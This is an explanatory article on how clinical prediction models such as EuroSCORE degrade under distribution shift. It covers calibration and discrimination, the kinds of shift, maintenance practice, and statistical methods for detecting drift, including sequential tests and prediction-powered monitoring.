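# Monitoring, updating and recalibrating machine learning models under distribution shift

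## What happens to a prediction model when its data change?

A prediction model estimates the probability of an outcome, such as death within 30 days, from facts about a case, such as a patient's age, blood tests and planned operation. Developers fit the model to past cases and users apply it to new ones, which works as long as the new cases resemble the old. Distribution shift (also called dataset shift or domain shift) is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The usual remedy is maintenance, which means monitoring how well the predictions match events and then correcting the model or rebuilding it on newer data. Most of the evidence on maintenance comes from medicine.

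The logistic EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying soon after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated that risk as patients and surgical outcomes changed. According to the review *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*, its developers fitted it to data on 13,302 patients, gathered by surgical teams in eight European countries between September and December 1995. Surgeons were still using it many years later. The national heart surgery registry for Great Britain and Ireland holds records of 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011. Over that decade, the patients' average age rose from 64.6 to 67.2 years, and the share who had only a coronary bypass fell from 67.5% to 51.2%. The average risk predicted by the EuroSCORE rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, but actual mortality in hospital fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number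 of actual deaths divided by the number predicted, fell from 0.76 to 0.37, so by the end the score predicted almost three deaths for every one that occurred. It still distinguished high-risk patients from low-risk ones about as well as before.

### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Those two results are compatible because they concern different properties. Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a randomly chosen patient who died and a randomly chosen patient who survived, the AUROC is the probability that the model gave the higher risk to the one who died. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The EuroSCORE's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout the ten years. The AUROC depends only on the order of the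 predictions, so halving every patient's predicted risk would leave it unchanged, although the number of deaths the model predicts would drop by half.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should go on to have the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two numbers that summarise it, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope. Both come from a regression of the actual outcomes on the predictions, on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk):

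log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The target for the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with risk set too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. If the slope is 0.63 and nothing else is wrong, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of about 80%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of about 20%. Analysts estimate the intercept a with b fixed at 1. Its target is 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk overall, while a positive value means that it underestimates risk. When mortality is as low as it is in heart surgery, the EuroSCORE's final ratio of 0.37 corresponds to an intercept of roughly −1. A model can meet both targets and still be poorly calibrated somewhere in the middle of its range, which only a full curve of observed against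 predicted risk would reveal.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that had both faults. Researchers built it to predict obstructive coronary artery disease, using data from 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. Others tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had the disease. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck even though the disease was more common there, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Evidently, the Innsbruck patients looked riskier on the model's inputs than they were. A difference in outcome rates between two places is therefore not enough to tell whether a model will overestimate or underestimate risk.

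Calibration matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on two million patients. Their discrimination was nearly the same, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. A buyer who compared only discrimination would have narrowly chosen NICE Framingham, which was the worse model because it overestimated risk. At the usual cut-off of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

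The direction of a model's errors can also differ from place to place. EuroSCORE II replaced the original in 2012, and the Netherlands Heart Registration's *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) evaluated it on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. It ranked patients well but consistently overestimated their mortality. In a local evaluation in *Factors Associated with Hospital Length of Stay After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting* (2026), the same score predicted about 31 deaths and 44 occurred. The intercept was 0.385, so the actual odds of death were about 1.5 times the predicted odds. The slope was 1.008, very close to the ideal value of 1, though with so few deaths the confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 1.35. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* (2026) found that bypass patients at a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above sea level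 died at more than twice the predicted rate. A correction based on the Dutch data would have lowered the predictions and made the underestimate worse in both places.

### What can change

To describe the possible changes it helps to write the data as a joint distribution. Let X stand for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The probability of meeting a given combination of the two splits up in two equivalent ways:

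P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, called the case mix in medicine. P(Y|X) is the risk for a given input, which a prediction model tries to estimate. P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(X|Y) is what cases with (or without) the outcome typically look like. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define distribution shift as any difference in the joint distribution P(X, Y) between training and use, and classify shifts by which of these distributions change and which stay the same. They wrote the paper partly out of exasperation that different groups used the same name for different things, with even "covariate shift" having contradictory definitions.

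Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an urban hospital whose patient population changes after it buys a group of rural practices. If a rural patient has the same risk as an urban patient with the same inputs, this is pure covariate shift. A model that estimated P(Y|X) exactly for every patient would stay calibrated. Real models are approximations that fit best where training patients were plentiful, so a shift towards kinds of patient that were rare in training exposes errors the model already had.

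Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia outbreak. The disease becomes more common but looks as it always did: a patient with pneumonia coughs no more and no less than before. The chance that a coughing patient has pneumonia nevertheless goes up. By Bayes' rule it goes up in a very orderly way:

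new odds for a patient = old odds × (new overall odds of the outcome ÷ old overall odds)

Suppose an outbreak raises the share of patients with pneumonia from 1% to 5%. The odds of pneumonia grow by a factor of about 5.2, both overall and for each patient, so a patient whose symptoms used to mean a 10% risk now has a risk of about 37%. Every patient's log-odds rise by the same constant, so a model that was right before the outbreak now has the wrong intercept, but its calibration slope is still 1.

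Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). In the strict definition of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, for problems where the inputs cause the outcome, P(X) stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues list statins as a medical example. Once many patients take them, a given set of risk factors no longer corresponds to the same cardiovascular risk as in the training data. Label shift also changes P(Y|X), as the pneumonia calculation shows, but the mix of inputs has to change with the outcome rate because P(X|Y) is fixed. If instead surgeons became better and everyone's odds of dying fell by a third, the incoming patients would look the same as before. The calibration intercept measures only the size of the error, so it would be identical in both situations and can't be used to tell which kind of shift occurred.

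Real shifts mix these kinds, as happened with the EuroSCORE. Label shift alone cannot explain its decline. If deaths had become rarer while the typical profiles of patients who die and patients who survive stayed the same, the average predicted risk should have fallen, but it rose. Covariate shift alone cannot explain it either, because older patients and more complicated operations should have raised mortality, but it fell. Both the mix of patients and the risk for a given patient changed. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, let the coefficients of such a model vary over time and concluded that it needs either continuous updating or periodic refitting. The intercept in their model fell steadily, which is consistent with surgery becoming safer in general. The coefficients of some risk factors also shrank, including those for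 poor left ventricular function and surgery on the thoracic aorta, while others, such as that for the urgency of the operation, held fairly steady. Lowering every prediction by a common factor would have corrected much of the error, but predictions would still have been wrong for patients with the risk factors whose coefficients shrank.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered simultaneous changes of this kind rarer than the pure ones and impossible to solve. Heart surgery casts doubt on the claim that they are rarer. Whether they can be solved depends on the available data. Someone with plenty of recent outcomes can refit a model without knowing which part of the distribution changed. This isn't possible with only new inputs, and Lipton and colleagues likewise call the task impossible in that situation unless one assumes something about the form of the change.

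Sudden shifts can also combine different kinds of change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic Systems' widely used sepsis alert after nurses complained of too many alarms. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, blame changes in the patient population during the Covid-19 pandemic, a shift in P(X). They add that the pandemic altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, a shift in P(Y|X). The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts also jumped elsewhere, even though hospitals had fewer patients. A jump in alerts is weak evidence by itself that a model has got worse, since a good model would also sound more alarms if the patients were sicker.

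Machine learning models can deteriorate over time, just as older regression formulas do. *Performance drift in machine learning models for cardiac surgery* (2024) tested five machine learning models and EuroSCORE II on data from 227,087 British adults and found strong evidence that all of them got worse over time.

### The maintenance loop

Maintenance runs in a loop. The model issues predictions and the hospital stores them. Outcomes arrive after a label delay, which may be a few weeks for death in hospital and is ten years for a ten-year cardiovascular risk. An analyst then compares the predictions with the outcomes, for example by the observed-to-expected ratio or the calibration intercept and slope. Somebody decides whether the gap is larger than chance would produce and large enough to matter to patients. If it is both, the team updates the model on recent cases with known outcomes,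 called the update set. The smallest update is recalibration, which corrects the predicted risks (for instance, with a new intercept) without changing the underlying model. Refitting is a larger update that estimates all the parameters again. The updated model then goes back into use and the loop repeats.

Few hospitals have worked like this. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, write that maintenance has by default relied on user complaints, as it did in Michigan. They would keep complaints as a last resort, after three other approaches: training models to be stable from the start, watching for announced changes such as a new coding system, and monitoring performance data so that a decline triggers an update. The pace of updating varies widely. QRISK's developers revise it every year, according to Jenkins and colleagues (2021), in *Continual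 updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, whereas the second EuroSCORE arrived 17 years after the data for the first were collected.

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, made a general observation about this whole family of methods, on the way to testing robust training as an alternative (it did no better than ordinary training). Recent work, they wrote, had largely relied on maintenance strategies that consist of performance monitoring, model updating and calibration at certain intervals. Generally, such approaches "either require detection of model degradation" or else "rely on explicit knowledge or assumptions about the underlying cause of the shift". For the maintenance strategies they cite three papers:

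- Davis and colleagues (2020), *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating*
- Davis and colleagues (2019), *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*
- Siregar and colleagues (2019), *Methods for updating a risk prediction model for cardiac surgery*

The observation also applies to a fourth paper, by Nestor and colleagues (2019), who grouped clinical features by their underlying concepts so that a model could keep working when the record system changed.

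The sentence makes two claims, and the sections that follow test both. The first is about detecting degradation. Somebody has to notice that the predictions have become worse, which takes enough outcomes, or enough trustworthy substitutes for them. The EuroSCORE's ratio of 0.37 shows that the predictions have become worse, but not why. The second claim is about the cause, which a team may know or may only assume. When a hospital moves from one set of diagnosis codes to another, its staff know the date in advance and can translate the model's inputs before any prediction goes wrong, so there is no degradation to detect. QRISK's yearly revision still assumes that the patients of the past few years are a fair guide to those of the next few, even though nobody has to raise an alarm or name a cause before it happens.

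## How much do deployed models degrade, and in what respect?

The EuroSCORE kept ranking heart patients well while its predictions became far too high. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found the same combination in models built by more modern methods. In two studies of patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, Davis used models to predict acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) that began in hospital, and death within 30 days of admission. Davis built seven regression and machine learning models for each outcome, including a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees) and a neural network. Davis then compared their performance on later patients.

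Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, report that the kidney study's models were trained on admissions in 2003 and tested on patients admitted through 2012. Their AUROCs stayed at roughly 0.75, but all of them increasingly overestimated risk. Over the same years, the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%, even though patients were older, took more medication and more often had a history of cancer or diabetes. If a model had kept predicting 7.7% on average, this fall alone would have lowered its observed-to-expected ratio from 1 to about 0.8. The real ratio may have been lower, because the additional risk factors would push predictions up.

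Davis looked for causes of the drift by comparing it with other changes in the data. Overprediction grew in every model as the outcomes became rarer, as would be expected of models trained on data from when the outcomes were more common. But the falling event rate was the same for all seven models of an outcome, so it doesn't easily explain why some drifted further than others. In the kidney study, the models' calibration diverged when the relations between inputs and outcome changed, which is concept shift. In the mortality study, the random forest, the neural network and the L2-penalised logistic regression were less susceptible to a changing case mix than the other models.

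An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients to the prediction error that the fitting procedure minimises. This pulls the coefficients towards zero and makes the predictions less extreme. Random forests and neural networks can learn that two risk factors together matter more (or less) than their separate effects would suggest, whereas an ordinary regression can do this only if the analyst adds a term for that combination. Either property could plausibly improve predictions for kinds of patient that were rare in the training data.

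The evidence for these causes is mostly that they coincided with the drift. Event rates, case mix and predictor effects all changed in the same period, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Davis concluded that regression models need checking and updating more often than machine learning models. That is probably too general. The penalised regression for mortality drifted about as little as the random forest, and Iwagami and colleagues found the opposite order in a study of hospital readmission. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (2025) reports that logistic regression in that study kept a calibration slope near 1 in later periods, while random forests and gradient-boosted trees (which build many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. Those slopes may have been too low from the start, so they are weak evidence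 about drift, but they suggest that a hospital can't rely on machine learning models to stay calibrated without maintenance.

### Calibration and discrimination across studies

*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) covers 15 clinical studies that tried to counter distribution shift over time, selected from 4,457 screened publications. Calibration got worse in all 11 studies that measured it, while discrimination got worse in 3 of the 12 that measured it. The remedies they tried generally preserved calibration but often did not help discrimination.

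The eleven-out-of-eleven result can't be used to estimate how often models drift, because Guo and colleagues included only studies that tested a remedy, and researchers have little reason to test a remedy on a model that still works. The studies also overlap. Both of Davis's VA studies are among them, and three first authors (Davis, Nestor and Siregar) account for eight of the fifteen. Thirteen of the studies used logistic regression. The studies had no common threshold for deterioration, so a slight change in one can count the same as a serious change in another.

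All three studies in which discrimination fell used data from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The nine in which it held up or the result was uncertain used data from several hospitals. Two of the three Boston studies, both by Nestor and colleagues, examined a change of record-keeping system. Such a change can leave a model without some of its inputs, which disrupts its ranking of patients in a way that a general fall in mortality does not. Pooling data from several hospitals would dilute a disruption at one of them, so stable discrimination in a national study is limited evidence that a model's discrimination is stable at any one hospital.

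The AUROC also depends on how varied the patients are. If they resemble one another, their predicted risks are close together, which makes them harder for any model to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models, whose median AUROC was 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in data from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar patients. Adjusting for this difference raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the choice of patients. Conversely, if a hospital's patients become more varied over the years, this pushes the AUROC up and can hide a real decline in the model.

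### The 91% figure

A much-quoted number comes mostly from outside medicine. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, observed degradation in 91% of 128 cases. Each case combined one of four standard methods (linear regression with a penalty, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network) with one of 32 datasets. The datasets covered the weather in Basel, flight delays at 15 American airports, the share prices of 11 companies and waiting times at four outpatient facilities. For each case the researchers ran 20,000 simulated deployments. They picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from a randomly chosen number of days later. They then computed

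relative error = mean squared error at the later date ÷ mean squared error at the time of training

and plotted it against the model's age. A value of 2 means that the mean squared error has doubled.

These were simulations, and the models predicted quantities such as a temperature or a delay, not the probability of an event. The 91% therefore doesn't measure whether predicted risks stay calibrated or whether patients stay correctly ranked. It is the share of cases that got worse, whether their error rose slowly or they broke down suddenly. The selection of cases probably biased the figure in both directions. Vela and colleagues kept only combinations of method and dataset where the model explained 70% to 90% of the variation at the start, and such models have more room to get worse than to get better. But they also left out datasets with abrupt changes, which would presumably have produced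 more failures. The 128 cases aren't independent either, because four methods share each dataset and about a third of the datasets are share prices. For these reasons, the figure doesn't estimate the chance that a given hospital's sepsis model will fail.

The individual curves are more useful than the total. On one dataset, the neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while the penalised linear regression, trained and tested on the same data, stayed accurate. Some other models stayed accurate for several years although their data drifted. In some cases the error rose and fell in a yearly cycle, even for flight delays and waiting times, where the original data showed no seasonal pattern. A team that checked such a model six months after training might conclude that it was failing, then conclude six months later that it was fine.

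### Models in live use

Researchers usually study drift in registries or research datasets, which leave out some problems that occur in practice, such as blood test results that arrive only after the model has made its prediction. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, therefore examined the stored predictions of two models running at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

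LACE+ is a logistic regression from Ontario that predicts readmission within 30 days of discharge. Vanderbilt had recalibrated it to its own patients. From January 2018, its monthly observed-to-expected ratio fluctuated for two and a half years without a significant trend. The ratio may have begun to fall in the last year of the study, which ended in March 2022. Even a real fall would be hard to interpret, because LACE+ is meant to benchmark the quality of care. Fewer readmissions than predicted could mean that care had improved or that the model had started to overestimate risk. The records may also miss readmissions to other hospitals, so an increase in those could have lowered the ratio without any change in care or the model.

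The second model, VSAIL, is a random forest that Vanderbilt developed to predict suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. Its team tracks the number needed to screen, which is how many flagged patients clinicians must assess to find one who later has the outcome. During the first year the monthly median was 19. In February 2021 the number rose abruptly, to a median of 136, because the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader group of patients. In the original group the median was still 22, although the overall figure alone would have looked like a collapse in the model's performance.

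A jump like this can occur when an unchanged model is applied to patients at lower risk. A number needed to screen of 19 means 18 false alarms for each true case, and 136 means 135, so the odds that a flagged patient was a true case fell by a factor of 7.5. If the model still flagged the same share of patients with the outcome and the same share of those without it, Bayes' rule implies that the overall odds of the outcome were 7.5 times lower in the broader group. The model may also rank the new patients less well, and Davis and colleagues suggest a closer look at particular clinics and subgroups. Either way, clinicians had to assess about seven times as many patients to find each true case, which affects whether the screening is worth doing.

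*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds in that time. The table compares the systems' performance in validation before deployment with their performance from the seventh month of use onwards.

| What the system predicts | AUROC, before → after | Calibration slope, before → after | Calibration intercept, before → after |
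|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of ward patients | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.36 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.41 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.17 |
| Adverse outcome, from CT and MR scans | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.19 |

All four systems came to overestimate risk, and their predictions became too extreme. For ward deterioration and sepsis, calibration worsened first. Within six months the calibration slopes had dropped to 0.88 and 0.86, while the AUROCs had fallen by only 0.01. The larger drop in AUROC came later. The scan-based system's slope changed the least of the four, but its AUROC fell the most and was already down 0.03 after six months, so monitoring calibration alone would have understated how much it had degraded.

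Falling event rates, which accompanied the drift in the VA studies, are an unlikely explanation here because the outcomes stayed almost equally common throughout (between 6.4% and 7.0% for sepsis, for example). Kopanitsa found that calibration was worse when more inputs were missing or late. For ward deterioration, calibration was about eight times as strongly associated with missing inputs as with changes in patient demographics.

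The study's great strength is that it followed models that were in real use and stayed fixed. However, the systems are anonymous and all come from one organisation, and the paper has a single author, so outsiders can't easily check the results. Kopanitsa excluded systems that anyone had retrained or adjusted during the study, so the four show what happens without maintenance and may not be typical of clinical AI. Some of the early loss could reflect the move from validation data to live data rather than the passage of time, although that wouldn't explain the further decline after six months. If the alerts led to treatment that prevented some of the outcomes, the models would also appear to overestimate risk. Each system had at most about 24 monthly observations, too few to show that missing inputs caused the decline.

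A calibration shift doesn't always matter in practice. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) covers models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two hospitals. Their AUROCs did not change significantly over the years. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but this made no difference in a decision curve analysis, which weighs the true cases a model finds against its false alarms at a range of thresholds. The corresponding author, Rezk, works for the software vendor Dedalus HealthCare, which has an interest in reassuring results. The finding is still plausible, because a modest error in the predicted risks changes few decisions if most patients are far from the threshold.

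### Can anyone tell in advance?

The direction of drift is partly predictable. The EuroSCORE, the VA models and Kopanitsa's four systems all came to overestimate risk. Where medicine is improving, it is sensible to expect overestimation by default from a model that nobody has updated for several years. This expectation is much less reliable when a model moves to a new place, as the tests of EuroSCORE II showed. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of a model for death from Covid-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled observed-to-expected ratio was 0.65, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the ratio for a new group should fall, was 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital about to adopt the model couldn't have known whether it would predict about four times as many deaths as occurred or about half as many.

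The size and timing of a failure are even harder to predict. Vela and colleagues found that data drift was not enough to predict them, since some models coped with drifting data and others failed without any particular change in the data. Knowing the method isn't enough either, because the rankings of regression and machine learning conflict. Some causes also come from outside the hospital. In an interview with HMP Global Learning Network, Dr Parikh discussed a VA algorithm for population health risk whose performance declined. The biggest shifts were fewer in-person visits, more telehealth and fewer hospital admissions, all due to the Covid-19 pandemic. Analysing the algorithm's training data would not have predicted these changes.

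Planned changes are the main exception. Vanderbilt chose to extend VSAIL to more patients. With an estimate of how common the outcome was among the new patients, its staff could have used Bayes' rule to predict roughly how much the number needed to screen would rise. They would still have needed outcomes from those patients to find out whether the model ranked them as accurately as it ranked the original ones.

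## How is degradation detected once outcomes are known?

Vanderbilt decided to screen more patients and could have predicted the jump in false alarms that followed, but most shifts happen without warning. Routine statistics can detect them when there are plenty of outcomes, though a single hospital accumulates outcomes slowly.

### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk of death for every patient, and the true rate has fallen to 4%. The hospital wants a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and an 80% chance of noticing the fall (the test's power). The number of outcomes it needs is

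n = [1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96)]² ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 3,500

The square roots are the standard deviations of a single patient's outcome at death rates of 5% and 4%. The multipliers come from the normal distribution, with 1.96 giving a 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test and 0.84 giving 80% power. For 3,500 patients, the model predicts 175 deaths. Chance can move the actual number by about 25 in either direction, so the test raises an alarm below about 150 deaths or above about 200. At the true rate of 4%, about 140 patients die.

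A hospital with 500 such patients a month needs seven months to collect 3,500. If the outcome is death within 30 days, it waits another month for the last results. Meanwhile, the model overestimates risk by a quarter. The wait depends heavily on the size of the error, because the difference in the denominator is squared. Detecting a fall to 3% takes about 800 outcomes, or less than two months, while detecting a fall to 4.5% takes about 14,500, or 29 months. The wait is even longer if the test includes patients from before the fall, because they dilute the difference.

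Large health systems accumulate outcomes much faster. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, monitored models on 1.57 million operations at VA hospitals between 2014 and 2023. At that rate, 3,500 outcomes accumulate in about eight days. A detector that works quickly on national data may therefore need most of a year in one hospital. Davis and colleagues suggest that small organisations could monitor their models jointly through existing health data exchanges. However, pooling data can hide a problem at a single hospital.

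### Checking every month

A hospital would not want to wait seven months and then test once, but testing more often makes false alarms more likely. If the hospital tests each month's patients separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Testing all the patients so far each time lowers this chance because successive tests share most of their data, but ten evenly spaced tests still have about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance approaches 100% as testing continues.

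Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed by simulation that repeated checking raises the false-alarm rate. They generated 1,000 streams of data in which nothing changed and recalculated an ordinary confidence bound as each stream grew. The bound was designed to be wrong 10% of the time. It met that rate when they checked each stream once, but when they checked continuously, the share of streams with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%. The standard remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests. This reduces the power to detect real changes more than necessary because it ignores how much the tests overlap. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* reports that the correction reduced false alarms for several common tests of whether data have changed, but often made them miss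 real changes.

A sequential test allows for unlimited checking from the start. One way to understand it is as a bet. Someone stakes £1 on the claim that the death rate has fallen from 5% to 4%. Whenever a patient survives, the stake grows by a factor of 0.96 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.01. Whenever a patient dies, it shrinks by a factor of 0.04 ÷ 0.05 = 0.8. If the rate is still 5%, the bet is exactly fair:

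0.95 × (0.96 ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × 0.8 = 1

In a fair game, the chance of turning £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. (If more than 1 in 20 players reached £20 and stopped, the players' average would exceed £1.) A hospital that raises the alarm at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every patient. If the rate has really fallen to 4%, the stake typically grows by about 12% per 100 patients and takes about 2,700 patients to reach £20. That is fewer than 3,500, partly because this bet can only detect a fall.

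This is the sequential probability ratio test, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Its weakness is that the analyst has to specify the new death rate in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas built a test that doesn't require this. It tracks a model's average loss, where the loss is any bounded measure of error on a single case, such as 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one:

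1. Measure the loss on a sample of cases from before deployment, and calculate an upper confidence bound U on the true average.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest increase in average loss that is acceptable.
3. After each new outcome, calculate a lower confidence bound L on the average loss since deployment.
4. Raise an alarm if L is greater than U + ε.

L comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all valid at once. Some of these sequences use bets like the one above, with stakes that adapt to the data. If the average loss since deployment never exceeds the old average by more than ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen δ. This holds for any shift in the data, as long as the cases are independent.

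The tolerance makes the test ignore harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a neural network on images of handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. Of these distortions, only moving the digits within the frame consistently raised alarms, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. A test for any change in the images would presumably have reacted to the harmless distortions too. However, the test's caution can also delay alarms about harmful shifts. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 cases from before deployment, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, L therefore had to be about 7.5 points above the measured rate to raise an alarm.

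Averaging since deployment also makes the test slow to detect a late change. The £1 bet has the same problem. If the death rate stays at 5% for a year before it falls, the stake typically shrinks to less than a thousandth of a pound, and it then takes about 9,100 patients, or 18 months, to reach £20. One solution is to start a new test at every time point and raise the alarm when any of them does. This no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but it guarantees that the average time to one is at least 1/δ observations, which is only 20 patients for δ = 0.05.

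The actual interval can be far longer. Restarting the £1 bet at every patient gives the CUSUM chart, long used in industrial quality control. With the alarm set at £40, it would raise a false alarm roughly once in 30,000 patients (five years at this hospital) and detect the fall to 4% after about 2,500 (five months). Detection is this fast only because the analyst correctly guessed the direction and approximate size of the change. More serious shifts can also be detected sooner. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) show that their method's expected delay is shorter when the average loss has risen more.

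The monitored loss has to be one that rises when the fault occurs. The Brier score, a common choice for predicted risks, is the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. For the model that predicts 5% for everyone, the average Brier score is 0.0475 if 5% of patients die and 0.0385 if 4% die. The score improves even though the model now overestimates risk, because rarer deaths mean fewer large errors. A test for a rising Brier score could well have missed the decline of the original EuroSCORE, which also happened as mortality fell. A hospital has to monitor calibration directly to catch this kind of failure.

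### Supplementing scarce outcomes with predicted ones

Some outcomes are scarce because a person has to supply them, for example by reading a scan or grading an answer. In February 2026, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extended the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas to this situation. A second model predicts the missing labels. At each time step the method estimates the loss of the deployed model as

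true loss on labelled cases + η × (predicted loss on unlabelled cases − predicted loss on labelled cases)

"Predicted loss" is the loss calculated with the second model's labels, and η sets how much weight those labels get. Systematic errors in the labels affect both terms in the brackets equally on average, so they cancel out. If the labels are good, the terms in the brackets remove some of the noise that comes from having so few true labels. The method sets η using only earlier data, because otherwise the errors might not cancel.

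As before, if the average loss stays within the tolerance, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. This holds regardless of the second model's accuracy, so a poor model delays the alarm but doesn't push the false alarm probability above δ.

In the experiments, the new method raised the alarm modestly earlier than a test that used only true labels. At each step the monitor received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In an image classification task with gradually increasing noise, the average loss passed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760, and the test with only true labels at about step 800. A method with no true labels raised no alarm. In the other main task, a small language model began to receive questions that were too hard for it at step 200, and its average loss since the start passed the permitted level at step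 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with predicted labels and 530 without. The quality of the predicted labels made a considerable difference. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at about step 450, which made the delay after step 280 about a third shorter than without predicted labels.

Zhang and colleagues measured these delays with a lenient limit, a 25% chance of a false alarm. A stricter limit would have made all the alarms later. Counting from step 280 also makes both methods look faster than they were, because the language model's answers had already become worse at step 200 and the running average took another 80 steps to show it.

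The method is less useful for the label delay typical of medicine, because the labelled and unlabelled cases at each step have to come from the same distribution. If a hospital combined last month's patients, whose outcomes it knows, with this month's, whose outcomes it doesn't, a shift between the two months would break the cancellation. Using this month's early results wouldn't work either, because a death is known when it happens but survival to day 30 is known only on day 30, so the first labels would overrepresent deaths. The method is much better suited to cases where a radiologist reads a random sample of scans.

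### Monitoring the calibration curve

In 2020, Davis and colleagues published a detector for calibration drift in *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating*. It keeps updating its estimate of the model's calibration curve and raises an alarm when the gap between the predictions and the curve grows.

A simple version of this curve is the regression behind the calibration intercept and slope, with its coefficients a and b. An ordinary analysis would estimate them from a batch of patients. The detector instead corrects both slightly after every outcome, by a method known as online gradient descent. If y is the outcome (1 or 0), c is the risk the curve currently gives for that patient and s is a small step size, the corrections are

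a ← a + s × (y − c)

b ← b + s × (y − c) × log-odds of the predicted risk

If patients have a predicted risk of 10%, the curve starts out agreeing with the model (a = 0, b = 1) and the step size is 0.01, then each survivor lowers a by 0.001 and each death raises it by 0.009. If 10 patients in 100 die, the corrections cancel. If only 7 die, a falls by about 0.03 for every 100 patients at first, and the curve moves down towards the 7% rate. A larger step size would make the curve follow real changes sooner but also fluctuate more with each death. The detector uses Adam, a standard algorithm, to adapt the size of the steps to recent corrections.

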